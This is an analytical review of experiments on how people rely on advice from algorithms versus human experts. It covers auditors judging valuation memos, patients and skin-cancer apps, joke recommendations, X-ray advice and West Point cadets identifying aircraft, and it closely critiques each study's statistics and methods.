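Managers disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of nearly $11 million. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap, calculated from the paper's figures, runs from about −$1 million to $16 million. With the detailed memo, the true gap could be anything from $5 million in favour of the human specialists to $7 million in favour of the system. A gap of $5 million in the specialists' favour would not be much smaller than the one that the detail supposedly removed. Even if the true change is as large as the one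 observed, a study would need about 265 managers to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-tailed test.

The manipulation checks, which test whether participants noticed what the researchers varied, went fairly well. Managers rated the detailed memo as more specific than the brief one (5.02 against 3.54 on a seven-point scale), and 82% correctly identified whether the memo had come from the valuation group or the valuation system. The other 18% stayed in the analysis, which probably made the measured gap smaller, since people who have forgotten the source can hardly respond to it. Managers also agreed that their firm approved of the source, slightly more strongly for the system (6.18) than for the human specialists (5.72), so doubts about whether the firm allowed its auditors to use the system are unlikely to explain the gap.

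### The elaboration likelihood model

Commerford and Holman use the elaboration likelihood model to explain why detail might close the gap. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed this theory of persuasion in the 1980s. "Elaboration" is effortful thinking about the content of a message. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation and their capacity, which includes having something to think about. When both are high, people take the "central route", weighing the reasons and fitting them into their view of the whole issue. When either is low, they take the "peripheral route" and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert. Most real judgements fall between the two.

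In the audit case, a manager who reads the brief memo sees a prediction that travel will recover to 90% of normal but little explanation, so she has limited capacity to assess it. She does know who made the prediction, and she may trust a team of human experts more than an unfamiliar program. The detailed memo gives her reasons to assess. Those reasons are identical for both sources, so managers who judge by them should propose about the same adjustment whether the memo came from the experts or the program.

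Under the model, the two groups should converge at a level that depends on how good the evidence is. Closer reading should make people rely on the advice more if the reasons are strong and less if they are weak. Five overwhelming reasons should have pushed managers towards the full $28 million for both sources, and five flimsy ones should have pulled both averages down, perhaps below the $12.76 million that the system's brief memo produced. Reliance on one source rises while reliance on the other falls only when the evidence justifies an amount between the two starting points.

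Commerford and Holman had other reasons to predict that more detail would increase reliance on programs and reduce reliance on human experts. In earlier research, people objected less to a program's recommendations once they understood how it arrived at them. Commerford and Holman argue that people defer too much to human experts at first, as when a patient accepts a doctor's advice with little explanation, and that details then give them something to criticise. People may also overestimate how well they understand a human expert to begin with, and researchers have examined this in medical experiments.

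All the detailed memos gave the same five reasons, so the experiment did not test the model's predictions about strong and weak evidence. It needed a second detailed memo with poor reasons. If managers had made smaller adjustments for both sources after reading that memo, that would have been good evidence that detail makes people judge the substance. The detail may instead simply have reassured managers who read a machine's memo.

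The five reasons also vary in quality. The decline in public transport bears directly on how many people drive, but the growth in air travel has much less to do with car accidents. The memo also compares park visits in July with a January and February baseline, when parks are quieter in any year. A manager who read closely might well have been less impressed than one who saw only the headline forecast, which would fit the lower adjustments for the human specialists. But she should then have been equally unimpressed by the system's memo.

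Commerford and Holman looked for signs that the detailed memo prompted more thought. Managers who received it spent longer on the case and said they understood the specialist's process somewhat better, but neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance, even with a one-tailed test (p = 0.09 and p = 0.06). The extra time could also come from reading a longer memo rather than thinking harder about it.

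The researchers also counted words such as "how", "when" and "what" in the managers' written justifications, on the theory that people use more of them when they think more deeply. These made up 1.25% of the words after the detailed memo and 0.91% after the brief one (p = 0.09, again one-tailed). In a justification of average length, 82 words, that is about 1 such word after the detailed memo and 0.75 after the brief one. In the paper's example of a justification rich in these words, the manager supports the full adjustment because the valuation group specialises in such estimates and its members "know what to expect as far as economic trends". That manager relied on the experts' standing, a shortcut that deeper thought should have replaced.

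Two other results fit the model poorly. Among managers who had the detailed memo, those who thought humans had written it rated its assumptions as much more subjective (5.63 out of 7) than those who thought a program had (4.29). The assumptions were the same, so the source still affected how managers saw the evidence, even though the two groups' average adjustments had become similar.

Managers also rated how far they agreed with the specialist's assumptions. For the system, detail raised agreement by 0.68 points on the seven-point scale, and managers who agreed more proposed larger adjustments. For the human specialists, detail barely changed agreement (−0.03), but agreement should have dropped if managers had read the experts' reasons and found them unconvincing. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is therefore better for the rise in reliance on the system than for the fall in reliance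 on people. Even for the system it is only suggestive, because managers rated their agreement after choosing an adjustment and may have been justifying that choice.

### Whether less reliance on the human specialists was a gain

Nobody knows what the right adjustment was, because the insurer is fictional, the estimate depends on how people will behave, and competent specialists could disagree about it. So even if the experiment shows that managers moved further towards one source than another, it can't show that anyone audited better.

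The fall, if it was real, may have been a good thing. According to research that Commerford and Holman cite, auditors often fail to test the data and assumptions behind specialists' estimates, and some only scan a specialist's memo for the conclusion. In an experiment reported in *Does Status Equal Substance?*, Gold, Kadous and Leiby (2024) found that auditors mistook a specialist's social status for competence unless prompted to separate the two. Auditors may therefore rely too much on prestigious colleagues, and a memo that shows the reasoning could correct this.

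But inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, have also criticised auditors for disregarding specialists who contradict the client. Management often wants a lower reserve because it raises reported profit, and the audit firm's specialists are one of the few checks on that interest. Here, the detailed memo from human specialists moved the auditors' average $3.46 million closer to what management wanted. That shift made the auditors' judgement worse by that amount if the specialists were right, or better by the same amount if management was right.

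The largest adjustments followed the brief human memo, which gave managers the least to examine and came from the source they were most ready to believe. On these averages, a regulator who mainly wanted auditors to stand up to their clients would have to recommend human specialists who write short memos, which would be odd advice.

In insurance, researchers can eventually find out whose estimate was better, because the claims come in. They could take old reserves whose final cost is now known, remove the names and dates, and give auditors the evidence that was available at the time. Some of the specialists' estimates would have been better than management's and some worse, so the experiment could show whether detail helps auditors tell which is which. It could also let auditors question the specialist, as they can in practice but could not in this study.

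### Later audit research

The study's main claims have not changed since April 2022. Commerford and Holman renamed it *Tell Me More?* for a conference that October, but the abstract described the same pattern. In a February CV, Commerford (2025) lists it as under revision for a second round of review at *Contemporary Accounting Research*.

Other researchers have varied what auditors and managers learn about an adviser, though not always by adding reasons. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla varied the source of advice and its stated accuracy rate. A high but imperfect rate increased reliance on human advisers more than on algorithms, especially when the decision was about what to report in the accounts rather than how to run the business. The researchers attribute this to people penalising algorithms more than humans for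 errors. Disclosure can therefore favour the human adviser, at least when it consists of a testing record that includes errors, unlike Commerford and Holman's five reasons, which mentioned none.

Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, found that auditors relied more on algorithms that learn than on algorithms that stay fixed when the estimate was highly uncertain. Knowing what kind of algorithm produced an estimate can apparently change reliance, even without an explanation of the particular figure. Because the comparison was between two kinds of algorithm, it provides little evidence about how reliance differs between human and machine advice.

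A rival explanation is that auditors discount AI-supported advice because it threatens their professional identity. Researchers who studied highly experienced auditors drew this conclusion in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), although they had expected to find scepticism about opaque algorithms. In their experiment, described by Gies College of Business (2026), auditors who first wrote about their own skills, unrelated to AI, discounted good AI-supported advice less. Those who did an exercise designed to undermine their confidence were more likely to discount it severely.

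Threatened identity alone does not explain why five reasons about car travel made managers more willing to follow a program. The reasons might help indirectly, because assessing them lets an auditor use her expertise, while a number alone leaves her little to do but accept or reject it. A study could test the two explanations together by giving brief and detailed memos to auditors who had and had not done the confidence exercise.

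Familiarity with AI may matter too. The Wisconsin School of Business reports an experiment with financial managers, the people whose figures auditors challenge. Managers whose companies used AI accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human. Managers at companies that used AI less trusted the two sources almost equally. Only 18 of Commerford and Holman's 98 audit managers had ever worked with an AI system, whereas Gies College of Business (2025) describes accounting firms as using AI every day. Auditors today might therefore show a smaller gap with the brief memo, or even favour the machine. But daily use also gives them more chances to see the system make mistakes, and in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing a model err made people less willing to use it.

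## Doctors and algorithms: whose reasoning people think they understand

Most patients couldn't say how a dermatologist decides whether a mole is dangerous, and many never ask. Yet they may hesitate to rely on a skin-cancer app that explains just as little. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) attributes this reluctance to people finding algorithms hard to understand and overestimating how well they understand doctors' decisions. The evidence comes from five experiments with 2,699 participants and a field study using online adverts.

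### Rating, explaining and rating again

People feel they know how a zip or a bicycle works, but they become less confident when someone asks them for the details. Psychologists call this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

Cadario and colleagues applied the same test to medicine. Each participant considered how either a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans to identify cancerous lesions. They rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7, wrote down how they thought it worked, including the steps and their order, and then rated their understanding again.

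In a poster by Cadario (2020), the average rating for the doctor fell from 5.08 to 4.52 after people had tried to explain, and the average for the algorithm fell from 3.99 to 3.83. The researchers interpreted the larger drop for the doctor (0.56 points against 0.16) as evidence of a larger illusion. But the doctor was still rated 0.69 points higher afterwards, compared with 1.09 at the start, so the exercise removed little more than a third of the difference. The rest could be illusion that one attempt at explaining didn't dispel, or it could be real knowledge, since most people have watched a doctor examine someone and few have watched a program do it.

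In Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, the same pattern appears for judges assessing whether a prisoner will reoffend, recruiters assessing video interviews and radiologists reading scans. Each experiment had about 400 online participants. Half rated their understanding before trying to explain the decision, and the other half rated it afterwards:

| Decision-maker | Human, before | Algorithm, before | Human, after | Algorithm, after |
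|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| **Recruiter** | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| **Radiologist** | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants here gave only one rating each, so they can't have lowered a second rating just because they guessed that the researchers expected it. The drops are also much larger than in the skin-cancer experiment. This may be because the instructions told people to write "GAP" wherever they couldn't explain a step, and people who have just marked several gaps are unlikely to claim complete understanding.

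One weakness of this method is that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, as *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports. People's ratings may therefore drop partly because they become humbler in general, not because they discover a specific gap in their knowledge of radiology. General humility alone wouldn't lower ratings more for the human than for the algorithm, but the human ratings also started higher and had further to fall.

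Bonezzi and colleagues think people overrate their understanding of other humans because they project. When asked how a judge assesses a prisoner, people imagine how they would do it and assume the judge does much the same. They are less inclined to assume this of an algorithm. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find such assessments easy, and told others that ordinary people find them very difficult. Among those told they were easy, trying to explain the process lowered ratings of understanding by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told they were difficult, the ratings fell by 0.48 and 0.91, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing people's view of their own ability changed how well they thought they understood a judge, but had little effect on how well they thought they understood an algorithm.

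In another experiment, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist or from an algorithm. Before trying to explain anything, they gave the radiologist an average rating of 3.25, compared with 4.17 among people who hadn't done the exercise. Ratings for the algorithm hardly changed. A few minutes of thinking about differences removed the radiologist's advantage, which suggests that the advantage didn't rest on much knowledge of radiology.

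### What a short explanation does

If people avoid algorithms partly because they feel they don't understand them, a simple explanation should help. Cadario and colleagues tested this in two further experiments. Some participants saw a diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis, and others saw none. One diagram showed the algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of moles known to be benign or cancerous, then classifying it as low-risk or high-risk. All participants rated how likely they would be to use a service that relied on the doctor or the algorithm, again from 1 to 7.

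| | Doctor, no diagram | Algorithm, no diagram | Doctor, diagram | Algorithm, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One experiment** | 5.18 | 4.61 | 5.32 | 5.31 |
| **The other** | 5.73 | 4.66 | 6.07 | 5.49 |

In the top row, the diagram closed the gap almost completely by making people more willing to use the algorithm. Willingness to use the doctor didn't fall in either experiment. Among the auditors, however, average reliance on human specialists fell as reliance on the system rose, although that fall could have been due to chance.

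The bottom row fits less well with the idea that people's preference depends mainly on understanding. With the diagram, felt understanding of the doctor and the algorithm differed by only 0.22 points, which could be due to chance, yet people still preferred the doctor by 0.58 points. Without the diagram, this experiment had a smaller gap in felt understanding than the other one (0.70 against 1.10) but a larger gap in willingness. Comparing separate experiments is a loose test, but something besides understanding probably makes people prefer doctors.

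The diagram's own effect is also uncertain, because participants rated their understanding before and after seeing it and then said whether they would use the service, so some may have guessed the study's purpose. Willingness to use a service also differs from reliance on its advice. Someone might sign up for a skin-cancer app and then ignore its assessment that a mole is harmless.

The field study measured actual behaviour. For five days the researchers ran two Google adverts for a real skin-cancer app. One said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and people clicked on it 3.29% of the times it appeared. The other said that the algorithm checks how similar moles are "in shape/size/color to cancerous moles", and its click rate was 6.36%. The sample was 14,013 advert appearances, which produced 698 clicks. Nearly doubling the click rate with a few words is impressive, but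 the longer advert may just have been a better match for what people were searching for. Neither advert offered a doctor, so the result can't show whether the gap between doctor and algorithm narrowed.

### Jokes and the people who know us

Patients misjudge how much they know about medicine, perhaps because it is technical. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied a task in which people should have the advantage, predicting which jokes someone will find funny.

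Cass Sunstein described an early version of the work in Valley News (2016). The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. Everyone rated 12 jokes, saw their partner's ratings of four of them, and predicted the partner's ratings of the other eight. A recommender program made the same predictions from the same four ratings, using a statistical model of how 454 people had rated the jokes, and was more accurate. *It's No Joke* gives figures for a study with 75 pairs and 33 jokes, in which the program correctly picked the funnier jokes 61% of the time, compared with 57% for people. Most of those pairs had known each other for more than five years.

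People were still averse to relying on the program, partly because they believed that human recommendations came from a process that was easier to understand. They were less averse when the researchers explained more fully how the program worked. The belief about humans is odd, because a man who knows that his sister will laugh at a joke usually can't say how he knows, while the program's method can be explained in one sentence: it finds patterns in how other people rated the same jokes.

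The aversion did these people little harm. Someone who took a friend's suggestions instead of the program's would get about four more wrong suggestions in every hundred, and might enjoy them more because they came from a friend. The same aversion to a more accurate cancer test would do much more harm.

### Slower answers to AI advice

In two experiments, reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) measured how long people take to accept or reject a recommendation. The decision takes about a second, and questionnaires about understanding can't show what happens during it. Participants saw an X-ray of a limb with short advice above it, such as "AI: Fractured", and pressed a key to agree or disagree. Each experiment had 46 participants, recruited online, who judged 196 images with advice labelled as AI and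 the same 196 with advice labelled as human.

In the first experiment, the human advice supposedly came from other participants. People took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice, but agreed with it about as often. In the second, the human advisers were supposedly trained radiologists, and people took 47 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI. Agreement differed only for correct advice that a bone was not broken, which people accepted 92% of the time from radiologists and 88% of the time from the AI.

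A delay can have several causes, so the researchers fitted a model called the linear ballistic accumulator, which treats a decision as a race between "agree" and "disagree". Evidence for each answer builds up at its own rate, and the first to reach a threshold wins. People may be slow because the evidence builds up slowly, as it would if they thought an AI's advice was worth less. They may also be slow because they are cautious and want more evidence before answering either way, which the model represents as a higher threshold. A bias towards one answer would appear as a head start for that answer.

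In the first experiment, the thresholds were higher for AI advice, but evidence built up at the same rate for both sources in the best-fitting version of the model. When the advice was right and people agreed with it, the threshold was 0.39 units further away for the AI. Evidence built up at about four units a second, so the extra distance added roughly a tenth of a second, close to the delay the researchers measured. They conclude that people are more cautious about AI advice, not that they consider it less reliable.

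The first experiment supports this well for people who agreed with correct advice, where the estimated probability of a higher threshold for the AI was 99%. The second experiment supports it much less, with a corresponding probability of 82%. For its other three combinations of right or wrong advice and agreeing or disagreeing, the probabilities were 31%, 70% and 83%, where 50% would mean no sign of a difference. The model also assumed that time spent on anything other than deciding, such as reading the label, was the same for both sources, so if the word "AI" simply made people pause, the results would show that pause as caution.

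The higher threshold applies to disagreeing as well as agreeing, so this kind of caution isn't rejection. A person who takes longer over a machine's advice may still follow it just as often, as in the first experiment. Van Maanen and colleagues also found a general preference for agreeing with advice that was between five and 30 times larger than the effect of the AI label. Neither source of advice gave reasons, so we don't know whether an explanation would remove the delay.

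### Patients and doctors who trust the machine

Some studies fit Cadario and colleagues' account. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI pharmacy*, patients felt they understood an AI service for preparing intravenous drugs less well than they understood human staff, and trusted it less. Other recent results suggest the opposite.

*Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants compared doctors' answers to medical questions with a language model's. They couldn't tell the two apart but preferred the model's, and rated even its low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors'. This is compatible with the finding that people distrust a machine when they know it is one. If the illusion of understanding depends on picturing a human behind the words, a machine that writes like a doctor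 can also benefit from it.

Doctors can be too ready to accept an AI's judgment. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in July 2026, reports two experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. The physicians could see from the patients' recoveries that the classification made no difference and, in the second experiment, that the treatment didn't work for anyone. Most still gave the treatment more often to the patients the AI had picked out, and judged it more effective for them. The slight extra caution that van Maanen and colleagues found in lay people does not protect against this kind of error. Because the wrong classification always came from an AI, the experiments can't show whether physicians would have relied as much on a colleague's.

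Explanations don't have a consistent effect on medical decisions either. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding an explanation did not significantly increase adherence beyond the effect of the AI's suggestion alone. Several participants said that the factors in the explanation didn't seem physiologically plausible. They understood it well enough to find fault with it, which the subjects of the skin-cancer experiments had little chance to do. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published a study in August 2026 on the "divergent impacts" of explainable AI for skin diagnosis on clinicians and lay people, so a diagram that reassures a patient may affect a dermatologist quite differently.

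### The double-standard argument

In 2013 an American named Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence, its length based partly on a program that rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that the program was proprietary, so nobody could examine how it had calculated his rating. Yet Bonezzi and colleagues point out that judges assess defendants every day without explaining how they reach their judgements.

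The philosopher John Zerilli, with Knott and two other colleagues, argues in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that such complaints often rest on a double standard. In their view, the reasons people give for a decision frequently aren't what produced it. A loan officer may take to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later cite the applicant's steady income. She needn't be lying, because she may not know what swayed her. If patients and courts accept such reconstructed reasons from humans, anyone who demands a full account of a machine's inner workings has to explain why the machine should meet a higher standard.

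Psychologists have shown that people easily reconstruct reasons for their choices. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely explained why they had chosen the face they were given.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they dispute what the explanation should contain. A friend who asks why Mary is staying in on Saturday night wants to hear that she is saving for a house, not what her neurons are doing. Similarly, a rejected borrower needs to know which facts counted against him, and a list of a neural network's millions of internal weights would not help him. Too strict a standard can also do harm. In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed that some uses of neural networks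 might have to wait until the systems could fully explain their decisions. If the network is more accurate than the human who does the job in the meantime, and the human is no more transparent, the delay will lead to worse decisions without making them more transparent.

Theunissen and Browning (2022) describe a debate in medicine between those who want an explanation for every decision a system makes and those who think high accuracy is reason enough to believe the system. Accuracy should matter most to a patient, but her doctor can't tell from a system's testing record which of its answers are wrong.

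One justification for asking more of machines is that people can question a human. A patient can ask the dermatologist whether she noticed that the mole had bled, and her answer may reveal that she hadn't, even if she partly reconstructs her reasoning. The physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* wanted to know an AI's reasoning above all when it disagreed with their own assessment, which is when a doctor would normally question a colleague. Giving reasons also commits a person to them. In later versions of the photograph experiment, people who had explained a choice they never made tended to stick to it when they chose again. So an inaccurate explanation of a past choice may still help others predict what the person will do next. This justification is weaker when nobody questions the doctor, and few patients ever speak to the radiologist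 who read their scan.

Patients also feel that they can't hold an AI accountable for mistakes in the same way as a doctor, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*. A doctor who could lose her licence has a strong motive to be careful, so it is reasonable to accept a little less explanation from her. But a hospital or manufacturer can be held responsible for a program, so the concern about accountability is more a reason to settle who is liable than to demand a particular kind of explanation.

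In my view the best reply is the one that Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, makes about shared background.

Hill grants that humans are opaque but argues that their hidden processes are stable and similar from person to person, while those of AI systems vary widely and change fast. Any radiologist can imagine how a tired colleague overlooks a faint fracture, but a program might call a mole cancerous because the photograph included a ruler, a mistake no dermatologist would think to look for. Hill also worries that AI systems will discriminate in new ways and conceal it by giving plausible reasons.

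The strength of this reply depends on who is receiving the advice. A radiologist knows from experience where other radiologists go wrong, so she has grounds for accepting a colleague's brief report and asking more of a program. A patient who has never read a scan lacks that experience. If Bonezzi and colleagues are right, he is mostly imagining how he would read the scan himself, so his confidence in the human radiologist is a poor reason for holding the machine to a higher standard.

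### Feeling that one understands and predicting mistakes

The ratings in these experiments measure how well people feel they understand an adviser. To rely on the right advice, people need to predict when the adviser will be wrong. They can feel they understand an adviser and still fail to predict when it will be wrong, or predict this well without feeling they understand the adviser.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Chromik and colleagues in which participants felt they understood a system after reading its explanations, but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that merely believing an explanation was available gave people a false sense of understanding, which could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. A link marked "How this works"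 could therefore increase reliance even among people who never click on it.

Useful information can also make people feel they understand less. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared an AI system with the Centor score, a short symptom checklist doctors use to judge whether a sore throat is bacterial. The explainable system improved accuracy, but participants rated their understanding at 4.68 when they saw the AI's performance figures and 4.82 when they saw example cases, compared with 5.20 for the checklist.

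Explanations can help people even when the machine is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study using radiology reports, some people who had been wrong on their own switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for an incorrect AI prediction. They seem to have used the explanation to reconsider the case rather than to decide whether they liked the adviser.

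A careful reader could work out from the skin-cancer diagram that a program that compares moles with a library will probably do badly on a mole unlike any in the library. Ratings of understanding and willingness don't show whether people work this out. Researchers could test it by showing people a set of moles and asking which ones the program would misjudge, then asking the same about a dermatologist.

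## Aircraft identification by cadets and the public

The skin-cancer diagram and the auditors' five reasons both partly explained how an adviser reached its conclusion. People can also be told how thoroughly an adviser has been tested, without being given any reason for its answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, varied that information in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

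Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. In real air defence, both relying on a machine and rejecting its output have led to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot missile killed three people. Faults in its automated tracking and identification systems contributed to the accidents, as did the established practice of leaving the missile on its automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

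### Ten rounds with an adviser

Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then did ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In the last five rounds, which were harder, a feature could be hidden completely.

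After the participant's first answer, a "team member" identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. In about one round in nine, the team member gave no advice and the first answer stood.

Participants read that some advisers had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" and that others were still in testing and training. The wording was the same for AI and human advisers. The researchers call the two versions "high confidence" and "low confidence", but the advisers never gave a confidence level for the aircraft on the screen. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes cadets looking at "the tool's own confidence indicators", which are different from descriptions of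 an adviser's testing and training.

The difference matters because a cadet can sometimes see that a reason is wrong, whereas a description of testing gives the cadet nothing similar to check. If an analyst says the aircraft is hostile because its wing tips are square, the cadet can look at the wing tips. The Israeli soldiers who saw more of the intelligence behind a strike recommendation could, in principle, have made a similar check.

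This description was also vague. It gave no test results, and a program can be tested extensively and still do badly. The description also didn't reflect the quality of the advice, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct separately from the description. Both kinds of adviser were therefore right about half the time. Participants could not discover this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds.

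### A little knowledge of AI

The 9,000 adults, surveyed in 2022, changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, and somewhat more often when the adviser was well tested. Horowitz and Kahn report that people followed a well-tested human more than a well-tested AI, but followed an AI still in testing more than a human still in testing. The researchers suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished program to a partly trained analyst. This would fit Aghazadeh and colleagues' finding that a stated accuracy rate helped human advisers more than it helped algorithms.

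The reversal can't have been large, though, because the testing record raised switching by similar amounts for both sources of advice. In the regressions, the increase was 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 points for the human analyst.

Whether the AI program was well tested made a substantial difference to participants who trusted AI more than average, but little to those who trusted it less. The effect also varied with skill at the task. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20% of the time when advised by a well-tested AI and 16% when advised by one still in testing, while people with low scores followed both at much the same rate.

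The paper takes its title from its result on background in AI, which the researchers measured by combining quiz questions, experience of using AI and general familiarity with the subject. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the lowest level of background, 25% at middle levels and 16% at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. In their view, complete novices are wary of AI, people with slight knowledge rely on it too much, and those who know most rely on it about as much as they should.

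The curve counts changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it doesn't measure over-reliance. The fall at high scores is also based on few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

A separate, more relevant analysis in the paper's appendix covers people who had done poorly in practice and then changed an answer on the AI's advice. As their AI background increased, the share of those changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. This suggests that people with more background were choosier about which advice to take. But the study didn't assign AI background at random, and those with more of it may simply have been better educated or more attentive.

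### Cadets and a matched public

Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows the reported percentage of answers that each group changed.

| | AI adviser | Human adviser | Well-tested adviser | Adviser still in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cadets** | 6.5% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
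| **Public** | 12.1% | 11.1% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (p < 0.001), but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference. The public responded almost the same way in every condition.

These percentages look too low. The same paper puts the overall switching rate at 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, and an average can't be higher than all the figures that go into it. In the public sample, the AI and human rates add up to 23.2%, and the two testing rates add up to 23.1%, so the researchers seem to have divided the changes in each condition by all the rounds with advice, instead of only the rounds in that condition. The cadets' figures add up to about 13% rather than 14%, which fits this explanation slightly less well.

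If that is what happened, the true rates are roughly double. Cadets changed about 17% of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 9% when it was still in testing, while the public changed about 23% in both cases. The conditions can still be compared, because each came up about equally often.

The 6.5% and 6.1% figures are averages over both levels of testing. They show that cadets had almost no human-machine gap overall, but not whether the testing record changed the gap. The Israeli soldiers did have a gap when given brief information, but they were deciding whether to approve a strike, while the cadets were sorting pictures.

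### What the error rates count

Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, and only when the advice came from the AI. They counted switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and failing to switch after correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier rounds with AI advice** | 516 | 1,592 |
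| **Followed wrong advice** | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| **Rejected right advice** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The denominator of the 3.9% figure, 516, includes right recommendations as well as wrong ones, so the figure is not the share of wrong recommendations that cadets followed. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, 1,180 in all, and should have received AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524. That is close to 516, so the 516 must be all the easier rounds with AI advice, only about half of which contained wrong advice.

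The more useful figures come from the paper's regression, which covers only wrong advice. Cadets followed this advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), making 20 errors in all. That is less than half the public's rate of 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The evidence is a little weaker than the paper's simple comparison suggests, because that comparison treats every round as independent although each person played several. The regression allows for this and gives a p-value of about 0.01, instead of below 0.001.

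The same correction gives rejection rates of about 90%, which is odd because people do not usually reject that much good advice. If half the advice was right, cadets received right advice about 258 times and "rejected" it 229 times, or 89% of the time. The rate for the public is 90%.

The explanation seems to be that the paper counts a cadet as following advice only if she changed her answer. A cadet who had already called the aircraft friendly, and whose adviser then correctly agreed, had nothing to change, so the paper appears to count her as rejecting the advice. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly would have scored zero for automation bias and would have counted as averse every time the AI was right.

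How often people really rejected good advice depends on how many of their first answers were wrong. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If cadets did as well in the easier rounds, their first answer was wrong in only about 59 of the 258 cases where they received correct advice, and they fixed about 29 of those mistakes, or half. By the same calculation, the public fixed a fifth of its mistakes, or 28% if its first answers had improved to 65% right by then. These estimates are rough, but the nearly identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1% may well hide a real difference in the cadets' favour.

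That would change Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept right advice. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups has the same problem, since much of the "aversion" was probably agreement.

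The error figures also exclude advice from the human analyst. Cadets changed their answers about equally often for both sources, so they may have followed wrong advice from the human just as often, and the 8.3% may have little to do with automation in particular.

### Training, skill or something else

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably made the cadets better calibrated, but say they can't prove it. All cadets study military technology and decision-making, and the academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets scored 0.41 on the AI background index, compared with 0.25 for the public. They were both more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public agreed by a wide margin.

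Those attitudes fit the researchers' interpretation. Defense One went further, reporting in its headline that West Pointers "can be trained" to evaluate AI better. But the researchers did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and the cadets and the public differed in many ways besides training.

The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft than the public, whose 52% score in practice was close to guessing. Someone who can see that the tail is wrong for a friendly plane will reject bad advice from anybody, whatever she has learned about AI. In the 2022 survey, members of the public with perfect practice scores changed their answers less often and paid more attention to whether an AI was well tested. The cadets showed much the same pattern, but these people had no West Point training.

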